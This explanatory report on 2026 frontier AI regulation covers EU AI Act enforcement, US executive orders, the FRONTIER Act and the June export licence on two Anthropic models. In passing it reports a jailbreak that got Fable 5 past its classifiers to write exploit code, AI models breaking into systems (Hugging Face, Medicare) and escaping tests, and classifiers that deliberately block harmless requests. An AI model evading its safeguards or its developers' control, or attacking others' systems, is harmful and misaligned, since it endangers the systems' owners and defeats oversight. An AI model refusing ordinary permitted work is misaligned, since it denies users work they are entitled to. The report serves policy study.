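Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever it is based. Larkmoor, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same duties as a French company if they sell in France. Before launching in the EU, a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative there to keep copies of the documentation and deal with the AI Office.

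A developer that sells its model in the EU needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it has to respect authors' and publishers' formal opt-outs from data mining. This duty applies wherever the training took place, whereas British copyright law doesn't cover training abroad.

A company can avoid these rules by staying out of the EU market, but it then loses customers in one of the world's largest economies. Published weights are harder to keep out of the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. That company would then have to give the Commission documentation about training it had no part in.

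### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them and depended on goodwill. In July 2026 it was still negotiating for access to American models such as Anthropic's, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

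It now has three main powers over the provider of a general-purpose model. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the company is complying, under Article 91. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The company must give access to the model, including its source code, through the interface that software developers use or by other means.

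Finally, under Article 93 the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, a provider can be fined for ignoring one. The provider may also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 93 can be used to stop a model from being made available on the European market. This power is strong for a hosted service but weaker for weights that the developer has already published. It applies to availability in Europe, so it wouldn't require a company in California to stop training the model or using it internally.

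*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must hear its side and show that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

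The AI Office needs qualified staff to use these powers. Fewer than a third of its staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending AI companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late for the first requests, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety,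 transparency measures*.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance. The total is uncertain because Borak's report gives "more than 30" as the figure for all the requests, which went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named the recipients.

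The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Under other parts of the Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

At a press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to particular incidents before. Regnier's answer had no legal effect on any company.

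In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. By early December it had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, a request to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, or a fine under Article 101. An information request doesn't mean the company has broken the law.

Some members of the European Parliament doubt that the powers are sufficient. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports their concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. A senior Commission official replied that the existing framework was "designed to be future-proof" and that the task was to implement it properly. The August requests don't settle whether the powers are sufficient, because a developer's refusal to withdraw a model would be a harder test.

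### High-risk systems face a check before sale

The Act requires a check before sale for "high-risk" AI systems, but not for frontier models as such. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or acts as a safety component in certain products. The provider must show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

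The provider often carries out this assessment itself. If Larkmoor turns its model into a tool for ranking job applicants, it will check the tool against the requirements, sign a declaration, add the CE mark found on toys and kettles in Europe, and register the tool in an EU database, all without needing an official's approval. Some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, including many medical devices and, where the provider hasn't fully applied recognised technical standards, systems that identify people by their faces. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the product can't go on sale, so the provider needs something very like a licence.

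Under the Act, a company must do more before selling a recruitment tool than before releasing the model inside it. This is largely because the Commission based its 2021 proposal on EU product safety law, where checks before sale are normal, and legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models later, as chatbots became popular.

The high-risk rules haven't taken effect yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that postponed them because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that will supervise the assessments. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

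| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Notification and standing duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those models; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on certain systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or of children |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
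| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems built into regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The ban that began in December also affects general-purpose chatbots. It covers a system that its provider never intended for such images if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Larkmoor can still launch an image generator in the EU without anyone's permission, but launching one without adequate safeguards would break the law immediately.

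## Does US federal law require approval to train or release a model?

As of early December 2026, a company in the United States can train a frontier model, use it internally and release it without any federal official's approval. It also does not have to notify the government when it passes a compute threshold, which the EU requires of developers that sell there. The federal government required reports on the largest models for about a year, under an order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. It has since relied mainly on voluntary cooperation.

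Both presidents acted by executive order, a written instruction to government agencies. A president can use an order to direct how an agency uses its existing powers, but not to create new powers over private companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority. Any compulsory scheme for AI therefore needs a statute that authorizes it.

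### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act of 1950. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Until the department set its own technical criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

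The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while the order was in force, lists what companies had to report: their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and the results of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). By 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department was demanding these reports.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, if the cluster's theoretical top speed was at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach the reporting threshold for models in

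10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At 40% of top speed, which is more realistic, it would take about 29 days.

The scheme only required companies to notify the government, so even a bad test result did not prevent a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued an order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, telling agencies to review all their actions under Biden's order and "suspend, revise, or rescind" them where appropriate. The companies' reports were confidential, so there is little public evidence of whether the scheme made anyone safer.

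### Could the Defense Production Act support a licence?

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Later presidents have used it more widely. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, clean energy and, in Trump's second term, mining and energy production. Three parts of the Act remain in use:

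- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities.
- **Title III** lets him pay for new production capacity through subsidies, purchases and loans.
- **Title VII** contains various other powers. Section 705 allows the government to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

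The reporting requirement in Biden's executive order depended mainly on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department had normally used that section for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Critics of the order argued that the Act was about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI calls these arguments legally dubious, though it concedes that demanding reports indefinitely in peacetime was unusual. No court ruled on these arguments before Trump revoked the order.

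Requiring approval would be much harder to justify than requiring reports. The memo describes two ways an administration might try it under Title I. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order companies that did not meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. Either would amount to a "limited and partial" licensing scheme.

The memo calls this unlikely, and the history supports that view. Administrations have rarely used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The first Trump administration did so in April 2020, when it stopped companies from exporting certain scarce masks and gloves without approval from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. That was a kind of licence, but it was meant to keep supplies for American hospitals. The government also used Title I during the pandemic to get masks and ventilators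 made faster, whereas a licensing scheme for AI would use it to hold production back. The courts would be another obstacle, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and a law written to speed up production is a weak basis for deciding which AI models a company may build.

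Section 708 might achieve more with less legal risk. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Without that protection, rival developers that agreed to slow down could face accusations of running a cartel. The memo suggests they could agree on shared safety standards or a limit on the growth of training runs. But an agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, and a developer trying to overtake the others would have a reason to stay out.

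Most of the Act's powers are temporary, though the section on voluntary agreements does not expire. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Congress had extended the temporary powers to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 3 September extended them again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Its funding runs out on 11 December, and the powers appear to expire with it. A bill before Congress would extend them by five years. If section 705 lapses, no president can use it to repeat Biden's reporting scheme until Congress renews it.

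### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American success in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also sets up a system for the government to examine the most capable models before outsiders get access to them.

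The system applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined by how good they are at hacking rather than how much compute was used to train them. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to be covered.

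This approach avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it measures the ability that worries the government. But because the test is secret, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, as it could by calculating its training compute. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

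Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government's 30-day access period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give the model to a group of banks on 1 October and release it publicly on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September. Some summaries are less precise, such as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), which describes access for 30 days before deployment.

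The order also bars officials from relying on its frontier model section to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models, whether companies are developing them or releasing them. In a social media post cited in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), the White House likewise stated that it was not conducting AI model oversight.

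This clause only prevents officials from using that section of the order to build a licensing system. It does not cancel any licensing power that Congress has already granted, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority. The same month, the administration used export controls to require a licence for two Anthropic models. A president can also replace an executive order at any time, and Congress can pass a licensing law regardless of the order.

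Trump had nearly signed a similar order in May. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May that was nearly identical to the final order. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. Morrison Foerster attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive.

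The main change was to the length of government access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR. The longer period in the draft could matter to testers, since 30 days is short for thoroughly examining a model that can work on its own for hours. It makes little legal difference, because a company can refuse to give the government any access.

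Lawyers at Skadden are more cautious about treating the system as optional. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) see the order as a sign that models with advanced cyber abilities may require closer coordination with the government. A developer that hopes to sell to federal agencies, or that may need an export licence, has reasons to cooperate beyond those in the order.

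Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may not help much when a model breaks out of a company's own test, because the main federal hacking law, like the British one, generally requires that a person meant to gain access without authorisation.

### Testing agreements, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it took its current name in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI also works with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

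These arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI has no more power over developers than AISI has in Britain. The June order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, while the NSA sets the threshold. A draft bill published two days after the order would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord isn't legally binding, so a company wouldn't break the law by ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

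In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported. The role may let him coordinate the agencies involved in AI policy, which include the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security. But to stop a training run, the Force would have to find an agency that Congress has given a suitable power.

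### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, so it may learn things that they have not volunteered to CAISI.

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. Falsely claiming that a model had passed an outside safety test could be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Careless handling of a dangerous model could be unfair, but the FTC would have to show likely harm to consumers, which may be difficult if the model attacked another technology company.

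The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach, but it can order changes to the business and seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models built with users' photos without proper consent. FTC settlements often last 20 years, so one with an AI developer could require regular safety audits for that long, which would resemble the continuing conditions of a nuclear site licence. But the settlement would apply only to that company, and the FTC would first need grounds to allege that the company had broken the law.

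### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is before the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft on AI policy that they published in June.

The bill covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would not require them to get approval, but all of them would have to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

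The largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, much as the MHRA weighs the benefits and risks of a medicine. The government would license the verifiers but not the models. If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

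The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The power to stop internal use matters because the 2026 break-ins began there. To use this power, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which has three parts:

- The possible harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
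- The model would contribute by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or certain crimes, or by evading its developer's or user's control.
- The risk is foreseeable and material, and is already present or impending.

Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary London company, opens a laboratory in California and the Secretary serves it with a provisional order on 1 March. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company first and let it fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. Larkmoor would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, on 15 April, so to keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding by then. A final order issued on 15 April would last 90 days,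 until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

Larkmoor could ask a court to lift the provisional order only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. It could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, DC, but the suspension would normally continue in the meantime. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A mistaken order could therefore keep a company's main product off the market for six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it.

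OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, which the company would have had to report. It is less clear whether the Secretary could have suspended the model. It was a cyberattack without much human oversight, but the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that the same model might soon do something far worse.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This seems right, because an emergency power depends on somebody noticing the emergency in time. OpenAI did not tell the Australian agency about the June break-in at Medicare until September.

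The bill would also take power away from the president by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not use the Defense Production Act for the same purpose to avoid the procedure's hearings and time limits. It might still be able to use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military, but the company could argue in court that the stated reason was a pretext.

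By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would make developers report more incidents. It would also set rules on audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement. It would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one.

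### Bills that come closer to a licence

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make testing compulsory. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over details of how they built and trained their systems.

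The U.S. Senate text would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying, and would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day for a breach. This is stricter than CAISI's arrangements because a company that refused to cooperate could not lawfully release its model. But a developer that took part in the programme and supplied everything the department asked for could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the programme's purpose as collecting evidence for future federal oversight, so Congress could add a pass mark later.

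The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by imposing a pause until a new federal department gave its approval. Unlike the ban proposed in Britain, which no official could lift, this pause would work as a licensing system once the department existed. A slow or underfunded department could prolong the pause without ever rejecting an application. The AI Kill Switch Act is about shutting AI systems down, not approving them in advance.

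| Bill | Main control over a model | Could a company proceed without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency stop power, with standing duties | Yes, unless the Commerce Secretary orders it to stop |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory evaluation | Yes, if it complies with the evaluation programme |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause until a new department approves | No |

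### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Obernolte said in September that he hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December as part of a larger package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That timetable left little time to rewrite the bill or settle a disagreement between its sponsors. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

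The new Congress looks more favourable to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group to work on AI safety bills. But Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed, and some of their incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it could take over part of their work.

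Democrats also disagree about what the law should contain. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Trahan's rewrite moves away from that restriction on states, which should help with her own party but makes Republican support harder to win.

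Requirements for disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of passing. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's outlet that both the large developers and safety advocates already support them. A power to halt dangerous models also has organised support, including from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. Requiring approval for every frontier model has much less visible backing in Congress and would contradict the policy in Trump's June order.

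Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If every Democrat voted in favour, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

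## How did two Anthropic models come to need a US export licence in June 2026?

No federal law requires approval for a frontier model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models. It used export controls, a body of law meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign militaries. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, both released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

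### How export controls reach a single company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences and writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Like the British rules, these regulations include a control list, and whether a listed item needs a licence can depend on the buyer's country.

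An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If a company in Boston shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, called a "deemed export". Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so showing the same material to an Indian engineer with a green card isn't a deemed export.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, with no published rule or public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before publishing a broader restriction. In August 2022, for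 instance, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and a public rule followed six weeks later.

The Biden administration had already added the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models to the control list in January 2025, in its last days. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as a worldwide licensing requirement. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove the entry until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026. Lutnick didn't rely on it, and it would have been little use to him, because people who chat with a hosted model never receive its weights.

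### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

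Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

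Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any foreign person, "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

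American users lost access to Fable 5 along with foreign ones, although the letter didn't bar Anthropic from serving Americans. The requirement took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might have helped to fix the weakness.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, attributed the shutdown to a misunderstanding. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models, since no developer can make a model that nobody will ever jailbreak.

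### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

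Lutnick lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three undertakings that Anthropic gave in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models; and
- to report malicious activity to the government.

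Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. No law requires Anthropic to keep the promises, but they are stronger than ordinary voluntary commitments because Anthropic could lose its foreign customers if it breaks them.

Anthropic also published its own, more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

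The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. However, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests from programmers as a result.

### Was the weakness serious?

Anthropic repeated the test with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could write the same demonstration code. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from China.

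The company ran those tests itself, and they covered only the one technique in the report. The government may have worried more about what somebody would find next. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic replies that nobody had found such a jailbreak in thousands of hours of trying, but it expects that someone eventually will.

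Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does such assessments.

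Commerce hasn't published that evaluation. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The letter may still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have a weakness, but CAISI's reported view makes it more important to see the evaluation.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export controls have traditionally covered things that a foreigner ends up with, such as a chip or a blueprint. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends it a question over the internet and gets an answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor who considers the government's authority "plausible", distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

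| What Commerce might be controlling | Who would need clearance | Fit with the existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good, but ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who get help with, say, a cyberattack | Arguable, if the answer is information necessary to make or use a controlled item |
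| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poor, because BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

Lutnick's letter affected every foreign user. To defend it, the government has to show either that using a model counts as an export, or that only a complete ban could keep the dangerous answers from foreigners. The second argument depends on how well Fable's safeguards work, and Commerce hasn't published its evidence on that.

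The first argument is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier guidance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its supporters presumably thought BIS lacked that power.

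The deemed export rule applies to a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed to anyone. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

According to the essay, the government will probably reply that giving someone access to a model is close to giving them the model, because they can copy its abilities through distillation. This involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

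The way the regulations treat ordinary software weakens the government's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The government could fairly answer that distillation is a more practical threat than this kind of reverse engineering. But distillation takes a vast number of questions, so it is a reason to restrict suspiciously heavy users, and it doesn't explain why a Canadian needed clearance to use Fable 5 for ordinary tasks such as asking about a spreadsheet.

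### Did Commerce follow the right procedure?

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, in section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence by letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the power against every foreign person. If the government argued that worldwide use is justified because a spy in Beijing can open an account in London, the same argument would apply to anything sold online and would extend a power over a few countries to every country.

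Lutnick's other power comes from section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which deals with emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. This helps the government, since Lutnick did exactly that. However, the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public notice.

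Four members of the House, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick about this on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

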